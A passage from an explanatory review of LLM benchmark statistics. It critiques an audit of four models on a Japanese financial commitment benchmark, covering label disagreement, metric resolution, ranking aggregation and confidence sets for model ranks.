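| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
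|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The order of the two judges reverses as the share of comments counted as toxic rises from 20% to 30%. The dataset doesn't establish the right share, so it cannot identify the order. Mistral Small's figures are what we would expect from a judge that flags almost every comment. Such a judge scores terribly if few comments count as toxic and perfectly if all of them do. The theorem behind the study is still sound, and the general warning about forced choices stands.

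In simulations with known response sets, Guerdan and colleagues also found that random rater error harmed the choice of judge less than differences in how people and judges resolve an ambiguous item. Collecting more ratings per item improved the choice, as did giving raters an option for every response set. With those options, one rating per item led to judges as good as those chosen using three ratings per item without them.

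### Scoring against one rater at a time

If raters may legitimately disagree, an evaluator can drop the idea of a true label and ask how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen rater. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores. They prove that the more common practice of taking a majority vote first can give a wrong score and even rank models in the wrong order.

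Suppose readers judge whether each of 100 company answers contains a commitment. On 60 answers, 40% of readers see one, and on the other 40, 90% do. A model that always outputs "yes" agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, and one that always outputs "no" agrees 40% of the time. But the majority vote of a large panel is "no" on the first 60 answers and "yes" on the rest, so measured against that vote, the first model scores 40% and the second 60%. The ranking reverses because the vote treats a 60% majority the same as a 90% majority.

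This change of target makes the score identifiable. A single label per item is enough to estimate average agreement without bias if it comes from a randomly chosen rater and reports what that rater thinks. Careless slips still cause bias, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge. JF-ICR's labels don't meet these conditions because they were adjudicated.

Resnick and colleagues don't recommend this approach for every task. If there is an objective truth and every mistake does the same harm however obvious the item was, the model should be scored against the truth, as with a tumour that a biopsy later confirms or rules out. If the truth is also unobservable, they conclude that no method has a theoretical justification, and that scoring against a panel of three can reverse a ranking that scoring against a single rater would get right. They consider this combination uncommon in practice, but exact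 accuracy on a benchmark like JF-ICR assumes it. The rubric is supposed to fix one right label, every error loses one point, and nobody observes the true labels. An investor who minds the model misreading a blunt refusal more than misreading a hedge has a reason to prefer scores against individual raters.

Average agreement has the drawback that even an ideal model can't reach 100%, so it is hard to say what counts as a good score. Resnick and colleagues suggest a comparison with groups of people, which they call rater equivalence:

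1. Set aside one rater's labels for scoring.
2. Combine the labels of one, two, three or more other raters into a prediction of the missing label. If two "yes" labels and a "no" preceded another "yes" on 90% of other items, the prediction is a 90% chance of "yes".
3. Score these predictions and the model's against the label set aside, and repeat with other divisions of the raters.
4. Find the smallest group that does at least as well as the model, interpolating between whole numbers.

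They tried this on three existing datasets. A classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.24 raters before they recalibrated its probabilities and 7.63 after. The original researchers had estimated three to five raters, using a different sample of comments and treating the majority vote of ten people as the truth. Reddit's net upvotes, used to predict which of two pictures people prefer, were equivalent to only 2.39 raters, although most pictures had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

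In the third dataset, thirty crowd workers had rated the credibility of each of 1,377 news events on a five-point ordinal scale, which the analysis reduced to "certainly accurate" or not. A classifier based on the language of tweets was equivalent to 0.48 raters, so asking one person about every second event would be just as informative. The actual rates at its four confidence levels ranged from 77.6% to 83.1%, while always predicting the average would give 79.7%.

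These numbers depend on how well the method combines the human labels. When Resnick and colleagues used raw vote shares as predictions for the Reddit pictures, the upvotes appeared to be worth 11.41 raters instead of 2.39. Raw shares are badly overconfident after one or two votes, so small groups of raters looked worse than they were. The estimates also become imprecise when adding another rater barely improves the prediction, as with the Wikipedia classifier.

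### Should a rubric settle the disagreement?

Some researchers want to preserve disagreement because it contains information. If 60% of readers see a commitment in a company's answer, that share may be more useful to an investor than a single yes-or-no label. Guerdan and colleagues argue that preserving disagreement also lets people decide how to handle ambiguous cases. The moderator of a children's site may want to remove every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while the moderator of a political forum may not. Neither can make that choice if the ambiguity was already resolved when the comments were labelled.

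Others see disagreement as a sign that the rubric is unfinished. Resnick and colleagues note that many content platforms treat their detailed policies as defining the right answer, so a split among raters shows only that a post is hard to judge. The physics problems support this position to some extent, because one sentence about the convention would have removed the ambiguity. The position is harder to defend for financial answers, since two careful rubrics can place the same refusal to comment two steps apart on the scale. Choosing one rubric makes the labels consistent, but a model's score then partly measures whether the model follows that rubric.

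It makes sense to fix the rubric first wherever an added sentence or category would settle a disagreement, because this takes little work and makes every later label more informative. The score should then reflect the disagreement that remains among careful raters, which requires evaluators to keep each rater's label. Letting raters mark every category they find reasonable would also help evaluators distinguish a considered alternative reading from a mistake.

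## A published audit in full: four language models on a Japanese financial benchmark

When Chang and colleagues audited JF-ICR in April 2026, they had one adjudicated label per item, so they couldn't estimate how often the annotators were wrong. Instead they varied the instructions to the models, the randomness of the answers, the metric and the method of combining rankings, and checked which conclusions changed.

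Chang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, all without step-by-step reasoning. Each model labelled the 253 items under every combination of five rubrics and three temperatures (higher temperatures make a model's output more random), for a total of 15,180 classifications. They scored these with exact accuracy, within-one accuracy, macro-F1, weighted kappa and worst-class accuracy. Their main condition was a balanced rubric at temperature 0.

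### 94 items or 253

The audited file has 253 rows, and the data viewer on Hugging Face also showed 253, but the benchmark's documentation lists 94. Chang and colleagues published a checksum so that others can confirm they have the same file.

The additional rows may be new exchanges. Peng and colleagues wrote that they would add training and test splits after expanding the dataset. But they took the original items from eight documents with about ten exchanges each, so 253 items would require either more documents or about 32 exchanges per document. Chang and colleagues raise the possibility that some rows are instead variants of the same exchange.

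If so, the audit's confidence intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if all 253 rows were independent. Suppose the file contains only 94 distinct exchanges, each repeated two or three times, and a model always gives the same answer to every copy of an exchange. The standard errors would then be about 1.6 times as large (the square root of 253/94), and the margin of error on an accuracy would grow from about 6 percentage points to 10.

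Scores from the two versions aren't comparable either. Peng and colleagues tested 22 models on the 94 items, and Qwen3-235B got 45.7% right, compared with 54.2% in the audit's main condition. Both the prompt and the items changed, so we can't tell which change caused the difference.

### How much the rubric matters

The five rubrics conflict on how to label indirect language. Under the literal rubric, "we will consider it" is a weak commitment (+1) because the words express an intention, while the pragmatic rubric treats the same phrase as typically a polite deflection (−1). The balanced rubric has the model weigh wording against intent, the strict one reserves +2 for specific promises with a timeline, and the minimal one has a single line for each category.

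Each model's labels under the literal and pragmatic rubrics, at temperature 0, compare as follows (the item counts follow from the published percentages):

| Model | Same label | 95% interval | Items that changed | Changed from +1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 63.5–76.0% | 76 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.6% | 74.7–85.6% | 49 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.5% | 65.2–77.4% | 72 | 33 |
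| Qwen3-235B | 83.4% | 77.6–88.1% | 42 | 23 |

Some change was inevitable, since the two rubrics give opposite instructions for common phrases. More surprisingly, the balanced and minimal rubrics, which differ mostly in length, produced the same label on only 68% to 81% of items. Chang and colleagues therefore don't claim that Japanese politeness explains the changes. They also didn't run any condition twice, so an unknown part of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

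They say that the changes concentrate at the boundary between weak commitments and neutral answers. In the raw counts, 136 of the 239 changes do go from +1 to 0, but weak commitments are also the largest class. The models changed their label on 27.5% of the recorded weak commitments, which is close to the rates for weak refusals (27.3%) and strong commitments (29.3%). The rate for neutral answers was lower, at 12.8%. *Fin_Agent at FinEval 2026* (2026), which describes a system for recognising implicit communication in Japanese, reports that the system's errors also fall mainly between closely related levels, including weak and strong refusals. So the boundary between +1 and 0 is probably not the only difficult one.

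The annotators followed a guideline that differs from all five rubrics. Under that guideline, "under consideration" signals a neutral answer, 0. On such an answer, a model would probably choose +1 if it followed the literal rubric and −1 if it followed the pragmatic one. Both would then be marked wrong for following their instructions. Accuracy under these rubrics therefore depends partly on how well the rubric matches the guideline, and a model that ignores a badly matched rubric can score higher than one that follows it.

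The choice of rubric also changed the order of the models. Chang and colleagues compared rankings that differed only in rubric, not in metric or temperature, and measured the share of model pairs that the two rankings ordered differently. For exact accuracy, macro-F1 and weighted kappa, the average share was 0.474, or 2.8 of the six pairs. Two random rankings would disagree on three pairs on average. Changing only the metric gave 0.193, and changing only the temperature gave 0.119. These averages have no confidence intervals, and some of the disagreement is due to sampling error because several models have nearly equal scores. Even so, a ranking under one rubric is of very little use for predicting the ranking under another.

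### Scores in the main condition

The table adds the rule that always answers +1, and the number of items each model got right, which follows from its accuracy.

| Model | Items right | Exact accuracy (95% interval) | Macro-F1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 0.617 (0.557–0.676) | 0.511 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 142 | 0.561 (0.498–0.621) | 0.389 | 0.358 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 140 | 0.553 (0.494–0.617) | 0.372 | 0.339 |
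| Qwen3-235B | 137 | 0.542 (0.478–0.601) | 0.361 | 0.340 |
| Always +1 | 139 | 0.549 | 0.142 | 0 |

By exact accuracy, three of the four models do about as well as a rule that ignores the question, and Qwen does slightly worse. The models' macro-F1 and kappa are far above the rule's, so they clearly can distinguish the classes to some extent. They correctly label some items outside the weak-commitment class but mislabel about as many weak commitments.

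Chang and colleagues tested all six differences in exact accuracy by resampling the items 2,000 times:

| Pair | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude – Qwen | 0.075 | 0.020 to 0.134 | 0.012 |
| Claude – Gemini | 0.063 | 0.008 to 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Claude – GPT | 0.055 | −0.008 to 0.115 | 0.080 |
| GPT – Qwen | 0.020 | −0.043 to 0.087 | 0.55 |
| Gemini – Qwen | 0.012 | −0.051 to 0.075 | 0.71 |
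| GPT – Gemini | 0.008 | −0.043 to 0.055 | 0.76 |

Two of the six p-values are below 0.05, but with six comparisons there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Holm's correction therefore requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The smallest here is 0.012, so no difference is significant after the correction. The main condition doesn't establish that any of the four models is more accurate than any other, even against the labels as recorded.

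The evidence is somewhat stronger across all the rubrics and temperatures. Of the 90 comparisons, 41 had a p-value below 0.05, whereas equally accurate models would produce four or five on average. Five remained significant after Holm's correction for 90 tests, and all five involved Qwen: two against Claude under the literal rubric and three against GPT under the pragmatic one. The models therefore seem to differ under some instructions. However, the 90 tests reuse the same 253 items, and the three temperatures nearly repeat one another, so the 41 results are far from independent. The tests also compare only whether each answer exactly matches the label, so they are tests of exact accuracy, although Chang and colleagues treat them as covering macro-F1 and kappa too.

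### The pass rule

Chang and colleagues set three requirements for deciding which metrics could support a ranking. Headroom, the distance between the metric's maximum and the score from always predicting the most common class, must be at least 0.15. Effective support, the number of items in the smallest class the metric depends on, must be at least 50. Spread, the gap between the best and worst models' scores, must be at least one standard error.

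| Metric | Headroom | Effective support | Standard error | Spread | Spread ÷ standard error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.451 | 253 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 2.4 | Pass |
| Macro-F1 | 0.858 | 253 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 2.9 | Pass |
| Within-one accuracy | 0.090 | 253 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 2.0 | Fail (headroom) |
| Weighted kappa | 1.000 | 253 | 0.045 | 0.088 | 2.0 | Pass |
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.000 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.86 | Fail (support, spread) |

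The rule tests only resolution, although Chang and colleagues call the three metrics that pass it "identifiable". Its diagnostics use only the recorded labels and the models' predictions, so they can't detect wrong labels. Exact accuracy passes, for instance, even though ten wrong labels could reverse its widest gap. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for errors in the gold labels. The intervals also leave out variation between runs and between ways of writing a rubric.

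### Headroom and support

Even as a test of resolution, the rule has problems that can be seen in the audit's numbers. The recalculations below are not in the audit, but they use only its published figures.

The headroom given for within-one accuracy is wrong and should be 0.051, because the correct baseline is 0.949 rather than about 0.91. The metric fails with either figure, but Chang and colleagues mention that readers who prefer a threshold of 0.05 would keep it. With the corrected headroom, it would pass that threshold by less than one item.

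Their explanation for the failure, that a high baseline leaves the models too little room to differ, also needs correcting. Under some conditions the models' scores differed by as much as 0.111, which is more than the whole gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This can happen because a model can score below the baseline. Across all rubrics and temperatures, within-one accuracy ranged from 0.806 to 0.957, so even the best result was only about two items better than always answering +1. The metric can separate models, but it would mostly give higher scores to models that answer +1 more often, which is a good reason not to use it for a ranking.

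Only the two accuracy metrics can fail the headroom test. A rule that always gives the same answer scores 0 on weighted kappa and worst-class accuracy, so their headroom is always 1. On five classes, such a rule can't score above 0.2 on macro-F1, so its headroom is at least 0.8. Exact accuracy passes with plenty of headroom, but the models use little of it. The constant rule gets 114 items wrong, and Claude's net gain over it is 17 items, while the other models' net gains are 3, 1 and −2.

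Effective support is a more serious problem. Chang and colleagues report an effective support of 253 for macro-F1, counting every item, but a fifth of the metric is the F1 on strong refusals, a class with only two items. By their own definition, macro-F1 has an effective support of 2 and should fail. A model that finds both strong refusals and never uses that label elsewhere gains 0.2 over a model that finds neither. Claude leads GPT by 0.122 on macro-F1, so these two items could account for the entire lead. The published scores don't show whether they do. Claude's interval for macro-F1, from 0.354 to 0.639, is twice as wide as Gemini's, which is consistent with a score that depends on a rare class.

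The interval is also unreliable. When the bootstrap draws 253 items with replacement from the whole file, about 13% of the samples contain no strong refusals. In those samples, F1 on the class is 0 or undefined, however well the model recognises strong refusals. The width of the interval therefore depends partly on how the software handles an empty class.

The figures for worst-class accuracy are inconsistent. Chang and colleagues say that it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 because the smallest class has two items, and they calculate the standard error of 0.35 from those two items. Yet they report values of up to 0.364, which is 4/11, so for at least one model the worst class was apparently the 11 weak refusals. With 11 items, the standard error would be about 0.14, and the spread of 0.30 would easily pass the noise test. The metric should still fail, because 2 and 11 are both far below the required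 support of 50 items.

### A threshold that equal models usually pass

The noise test compares the best model with the worst. Even if all four models were equally good, random variation would spread out their scores. According to the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*, the average gap between the highest and lowest of four independent, normally distributed scores is 2.06 standard deviations, twice the audit's threshold.

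The models' scores aren't independent, because all four models answer the same items. A sample with many easy items raises every score, which makes the gaps steadier than the scores. If each score has a standard error $\sigma$ and any two scores have a correlation $\rho$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The six confidence intervals for differences in exact accuracy have an average width of 0.118, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.030. With $\sigma=0.031$, the correlation is about 0.53. The expected spread among four equally good models is then

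$$2.06\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\approx1.4\,\sigma$$

A threshold of one standard error is therefore below the average result for equally accurate models. Four such models would pass about 89% of the time if their scores were independent, and about 73% of the time with this correlation.

The threshold also gets easier to pass with more models. Ten equally good models with independent scores would have an average spread of 3.1 standard errors, so a benchmark with a long leaderboard would pass almost regardless of its quality.

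For a conventional 5% test, the University of Washington's *Critical values for the Studentized range* gives a limit of 3.63 standard errors for four independent scores. Allowing for the correlation between the models' scores lowers the limit to about 2.5. The spread in exact accuracy is 2.4, just below the limit, which agrees with the result of Holm's correction. If the correlation is similar for the other metrics, weighted kappa also falls below the limit at 2.0, while macro-F1 exceeds it at 2.9 but still has a class of only two items. With a 5% limit and the stated definition of support, no metric on JF-ICR would pass.

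The audit's threshold is so low that all three metrics would still pass even if the data had a serious problem. If the 253 rows were copies of 94 exchanges and the standard errors were 1.6 times as large, the ratios would fall to about 1.5 for exact accuracy, 1.8 for macro-F1 and 1.2 for weighted kappa.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a similar ratio of spread to noise on benchmarks that developers use while training language models. They checked whether small models trained on 25 different collections of text ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same collections. The ratio explained 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings matched, while spread alone and noise alone predicted it poorly. But they measured noise as the fluctuation of a model's score near the end of training, not as sampling error from a limited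 set of items. Their result supports dividing spread by noise, but it is not evidence for a threshold of 1.

### Three ways of combining the rankings

Chang and colleagues then asked whether the metrics led to a single overall ranking. Fifteen combinations of rubric and temperature, scored by the three passing metrics, give 45 rankings of the four models. With all five metrics there are 75. They combined them in three ways:

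- Bradley–Terry gives each model a strength, chosen so that differences in strength best predict how often one model beats another.
- The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats in each ranking.
- Ranked Pairs accepts the pairwise results in order, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that contradict those already accepted.

With only the passing metrics, all three methods ranked the models in the order Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen. With all five metrics, Bradley–Terry put Qwen ahead of Gemini, while the other two methods kept Gemini ahead. Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the two failing metrics, because it disappeared when they removed either one.

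Their leave-one-out results fit that explanation poorly. Claude was first and GPT second in every row of this table, so only third place matters:

| Metrics used | Third by Bradley–Terry | Third by Borda | Third by Ranked Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |
| The three that pass | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| All but within-one accuracy | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini |
| All but worst-class accuracy | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
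| All but exact accuracy | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| All but macro-F1 | Qwen | Qwen | Qwen |
| All but weighted kappa | Qwen | Gemini | Gemini |

Removing exact accuracy or macro-F1 also restores agreement between the methods, even though both failing metrics remain. The methods then agree on the opposite order, with Qwen third and Gemini last. So agreement doesn't show that a bad metric was removed or that the order is right. Chang and colleagues also write that keeping either failing metric is enough to cause disagreement. That holds when the metric is used alone, but the methods still fully agree in the rows without within-one accuracy and without worst-class accuracy, where one failing metric remains.

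A simpler explanation is that Gemini and Qwen are nearly tied. They differ by three items in exact accuracy and by 0.001 in weighted kappa in the main condition, and Gemini wins only 60% of their 45 comparisons on the passing metrics. A small change in the set of metrics can reverse the ranking of two models this close. Chang and colleagues say their data can't rule out this explanation.

Tied scores probably explain why Bradley–Terry and Borda could disagree. Every pair of models is compared equally often here, so without ties both methods would produce the same order, because a model's Bradley–Terry strength rises with its total number of wins, which is its Borda score. The two can differ only if they handle ties differently, for example if one drops a tie and the other splits the point. Worst-class accuracy produces ties easily, since every model that misses both strong refusals scores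 0. The disagreement that the audit traces to failing metrics may therefore come from how the software handles ties.

The agreement on Claude's first place is better supported, since Claude wins between 67% and 82% of its comparisons with each of the others on the passing metrics. But the 45 rankings all come from the same 253 items. If those items or their labels happen to favour Claude, the advantage appears in all 45. Combining more rubrics and metrics makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't reduce the error from using one small set of items and labels.

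Chang and colleagues also report a permutation test in which the models' order was more consistent across conditions than chance would produce, with a p-value below 0.01. As they describe it, the test shuffles each pair's wins and losses among the conditions and recalculates how often the pair's results contradict the overall ranking. Shuffling doesn't change how often a model wins, so the recalculated figure would never change. The reported range of shuffled results, from 2.31 to 3.15, must come from a different procedure, and the p-value is hard to interpret without knowing that procedure.

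### How well the defences hold up

Chang and colleagues anticipate the objection that they could have chosen the thresholds to get a convenient result. They say that they fixed the rule beforehand and that the verdict follows mechanically from the table. With the published diagnostics, the same three metrics pass at any headroom threshold from 0.10 to 0.45, and at any support threshold from 3 to 253. The definitions matter far more than the exact thresholds, because counting the two strong refusals as macro-F1's support would reverse the verdict on macro-F1 at any support threshold above 2.

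Fixing a rule in advance also protects less here than it usually would, because headroom and effective support depend only on the class counts. Anyone who had opened the file could have worked out that within-one and worst-class accuracy would fail before running any model. The same team was stricter in *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), where they preregistered their analysis of language models that judge investment reasoning, locking the plan before collecting any data. They would publish a headline ranking only if the average weighted kappa between judges was at least 0.4, and no ranking at all if it was below 0.2. For JF-ICR, they list a preregistered replication on another benchmark as future work. Even a preregistered threshold can be a poor one, and preregistering a noise test that equal models usually pass would not make it stronger.

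Chang and colleagues' other defence is that they claim very little. They present the audit as a way of reporting results, not as a new leaderboard, and say that the ranking and the specific metric failures may not carry over to other datasets. This answers most complaints about using only one benchmark and four models, but it doesn't excuse errors in the analysis, such as the baseline for within-one accuracy or the support credited to macro-F1. However, they published the class counts, rubrics, paired intervals and full leave-one-out results, so others can find and correct these errors without rerunning the models.

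## From audit to ranking claim: rules for what may be reported

Chang and colleagues approved or rejected each metric as a whole, and a metric that passed could support a ranking of all four models. But a metric may separate some pairs of models and not others, so an auditor has to decide what may be reported for each pair.

No published procedure runs from doubtful labels all the way to a permitted claim. The steps below are a synthesis of the methods discussed so far, and nobody has tested them as a whole:

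1. Name the target: the rubric that defines the true label, the metric that matters to the reader, and whether the claim concerns only these items or all items of this kind.
2. State how many labels may be wrong, in what way, and what evidence supports that figure.
3. Compute the range of true scores that such errors allow or, if experts have relabelled a random subsample, a corrected score.
4. Check resolution: how well a constant answer scores, and how many items the smallest relevant class contains.
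5. For each pair of models, test whether the order survives sampling error and label error together, with a correction for the number of pairs.
6. Publish the strongest claim that the surviving pairs support. This may be a full order, tiers, a single pair or no ranking.

The scope chosen in step 1 determines whether there is anything to test. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that the gap between two models on exactly the items evaluated is a fixed quantity. No test is needed to show that Claude matched more of the 253 recorded labels than GPT did, but most leaderboard readers want to know more than that.

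Step 5 can be a single test. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe tests with an indifference margin, which ask whether model A beats model B by more than some amount $\delta$. They suggest it for differences too small to matter in practice, but it also works for wrong labels. Correcting one label moves a gap in exact accuracy by at most two items, so if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong,

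$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\Delta_{\text{recorded}}-2e$$

With $\delta=2e$, a pair passes only if sampling error and wrong labels, however those labels are placed, cannot together explain the lead. This test is strict, so an auditor with good reason to think that label errors are independent of the models and evenly spread over the wrong classes can drop the margin.

Tiers also need a careful definition. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, place a model in tier 2 if some model has certainly beaten it, in tier 3 if one of the models that beat it is in tier 2, and so on. Suppose the tests establish only that A beats C and D. Then A and B are in tier 1, and C and D are in tier 2. But B is in tier 1 only because no model has certainly beaten it, so the tiers don't justify the claim that B is better than C.

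### The procedure applied to JF-ICR

The target is the label under Peng and colleagues' guideline, for Japanese investor exchanges in general. The models worked from a different rubric, which already affects their scores. The only evidence of label errors is the agreement between the two annotators, which suggests very roughly ten wrong labels, or 4%. The table uses the scores from the audit's main condition.

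| Metric | What up to ten wrong labels can do | Resolution on 253 items | Ranking claim left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | Reverse the widest gap, 19 items | No pair significant after Holm's correction | None |
| Weighted kappa | Unknown without each model's answers item by item | Spread of 2.0 standard errors, where a 5% test requires about 2.5 | None |
| Macro-F1 | Two can shift a score by 0.2 | A fifth of the score depends on 2 items | None |
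| Balanced accuracy | One can shift a score by 0.1 | A fifth of the score depends on 2 items | None (the audit did not score it) |
| Within-one accuracy | Lower a score by 0.04, the whole spread between the models | Always answering +1 scores 0.949 | None |
| Worst-class accuracy | One can shift a score by 0.5 | 2 items in the smallest class | None |

With 4% of the labels in doubt, the margin for exact accuracy is 0.08, which is more than the widest gap of 0.075, so no ranking passes. Adding items would not change this if the gaps stayed the same. But if relabelling showed that at most 1% of the labels were wrong, the margin would fall to 0.02, and a gap of 0.075 would have an 80% chance of passing with about 560 items, before any correction for the number of pairs.

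Outside the main condition, GPT's lead over Qwen under the pragmatic rubric remained significant after Holm's correction, but it fails step 1. That rubric conflicts with the annotators' guideline, so GPT may lead because it followed its instructions less closely.

A researcher may therefore report that, with the balanced rubric at temperature 0, Claude matched 156 of the 253 recorded labels and the other three models matched 137 to 142, but that these data don't establish an order. The researcher may also report that each model does better than a constant answer against the recorded labels, because all four confidence intervals for weighted kappa start at 0.255 or higher.

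### Confidence sets for ranks

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much of an order the data support. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, construct confidence sets for ranks, meaning the ranks a country or neighbourhood could have given the uncertainty in its score. For models, the evaluator tests every pair and counts the clear results. With $M$ models, the possible ranks of model $j$ run

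$$\text{from}\quad 1+\#\{\text{models clearly better than } j\}\quad\text{to}\quad M-\#\{\text{models clearly worse than } j\}$$

On JF-ICR, no difference in exact accuracy is significant after correction for all six pairs, so each model's simultaneous set includes every rank from 1 to 4. A marginal set covers only one model's rank and so corrects for fewer comparisons. Claude's would run from 1 to 3, because its lead over Qwen has a p-value of 0.012 and the threshold for the smallest of three p-values is 0.0167. This narrower set is valid for someone who decided beforehand to ask about Claude, but someone who picked Claude because it came first needs the simultaneous sets.

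Confidence sets for ranks can be quite informative when the differences are large. Mogstad and colleagues found that conclusions about which countries do best and worst in reading, mathematics and science were fairly robust. Their ranking of the 50 largest US commuting zones by social mobility was also fairly robust, but their ranking of all the zones was much less informative.

The result also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each asked with 100 prompts. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a single possible rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the sets of possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The averages were the same in both analyses. For JF-ICR, the same issue arises if the 253 rows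 turn out to be variants of 94 exchanges.

Checking the results repeatedly invalidates the guaranteed error rate. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked the rank sets 200 times as answers came in. Sets with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used. Their own method, which stays valid however often the results are checked, was wrong in 1.6% of runs. A leaderboard updated every week needs a method like this.

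Kotawala proposes a simpler number for each pair, the resolution ratio. It is the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size at the 5% level:

$$q=\frac{N}{N^*},\qquad N^*=\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item difference between the two models' scores. A ratio of 1 requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for ordinary significance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten had ratios below 1. The count rose to six when Kotawala allowed for correlation between questions on the same subject.

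These rounded figures come from applying the formula to the published differences and intervals for exact accuracy on JF-ICR. The last column shows the worst case, in which every wrong label favours the leader.

| Pair | Lead in items | Items needed | Wrong labels that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude – Qwen | 19 | 300 | 10 |
| Claude – Gemini | 16 | 430 | 9 |
| Claude – GPT | 14 | 650 | 8 |
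| GPT – Qwen | 5 | 5,500 | 3 |
| Gemini – Qwen | 3 | 14,000 | 2 |
| GPT – Gemini | 2 | 19,000 | 2 |

The 253 items are too few for any of the six pairs. The estimates of how many items are needed are probably too low for Claude's pairs, because the model that ranks first has usually had some luck, which inflates its observed lead. Correcting for six comparisons also raises the requirement of 300 items to about 460.

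As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio contains no more information than a p-value for a single pair, but benchmark designers can use it to see how much work remains. Both the ratio and the confidence sets for ranks assume that the recorded labels are correct, so the procedure needs a margin for wrong labels.

### Does the order hold under every definition?

A ranking can also depend on choices that no confidence interval covers, such as which items count and how the evaluator averages them. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, propose that a claim should stand only if it holds under every definition of the metric that reviewers have accepted. They check the winner, the full ranking and each pair separately, because the winner may stay the same even when the order below it changes.

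In AgentDojo, a test of how often attacks on AI agents succeed, the ranking of models depends partly on how successes are counted. By the published definition, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time against Claude 3.5, 20.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o mini. Under another documented way of counting the same outcomes, the rates were 1.3%, 32.0% and 19.7%. Claude 3.5 still has the lowest rate, but Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o mini change places. Across three benchmarks chosen for close study, 13 of the 15 pairwise orders that held under the main definitions also held after disputed definitions were added.

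That's encouraging, but three hand-picked cases don't show how common stable orders are. Qin and Tong also tried to check published claims for 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection. They couldn't finish 110 of them because evidence was missing, often the original outputs or the record linking those outputs to the claim. In a random draw of ten, they completed three, none of which had a single winner under all the accepted definitions.

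The rule's reliability depends on the list of definitions. On BEIR, a benchmark for search systems, two of three pairwise orders were stable across five ways of scoring, but none was stable across 25. Someone who wants a stable ranking can therefore get one by keeping the list short.

A ranking that stays the same across metrics can still be due to chance. In JF-ICR's main condition, exact accuracy, macro-F1 and weighted kappa give the same order for five of the six model pairs, and only Gemini and Qwen change places. GPT ranks above Gemini on all three metrics, but its lead in exact accuracy is two items. All three metrics use the same answers and labels, so chance tends to shift them in the same direction. Definition checks can therefore supplement a test of sampling error but can't replace it.

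### Agreement gates

*ValueBlindBench* makes the permitted claim depend on whether judges agree. Four models wrote 1,000 explanations of trading decisions, and three language models scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria. A headline ranking requires the judges' average kappa to be at least 0.4. Below that, the evaluator may report only a problem with the rubric or the judges, and below 0.2 the evaluation stops. Even when kappa is high enough, a claim must still hold when each judge is removed in turn and pass a check against texts of known quality.

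Overall kappa was 0.72, but it was only 0.20 on one criterion, awareness of constraints. Under the gates, three significant differences between models on that criterion therefore lost their headline status. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with every judge and in every resample. The other three models' averages differed by at most 0.027 points, and their order changed when Claude no longer served as a judge, so Chang and colleagues declared them tied.

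Although the judges agreed closely enough to pass the agreement gate, the texts of known quality showed that they could barely tell short, correct explanations from long, confident, wrong ones. The fifty short, correct explanations averaged 1.54 and the wrong ones 1.44, while ordinary explanations averaged 4.35. A gate based on kappa can therefore screen out noisy judges, but passing it doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

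Chang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a penalty on explanations of fewer than about 60 words, and downgrade Claude's first place to a qualified claim. Their own figures cast doubt on this penalty. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Qwen had nearly the same average score, although 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were that short, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's and none of Qwen's. A 2.8-point penalty for length alone would have put Gemini far behind. The judges may also have had some reason to mark down the short control texts, which contained no hedging, because one of the six criteria was the handling of uncertainty.

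### Setting thresholds before ranking the models

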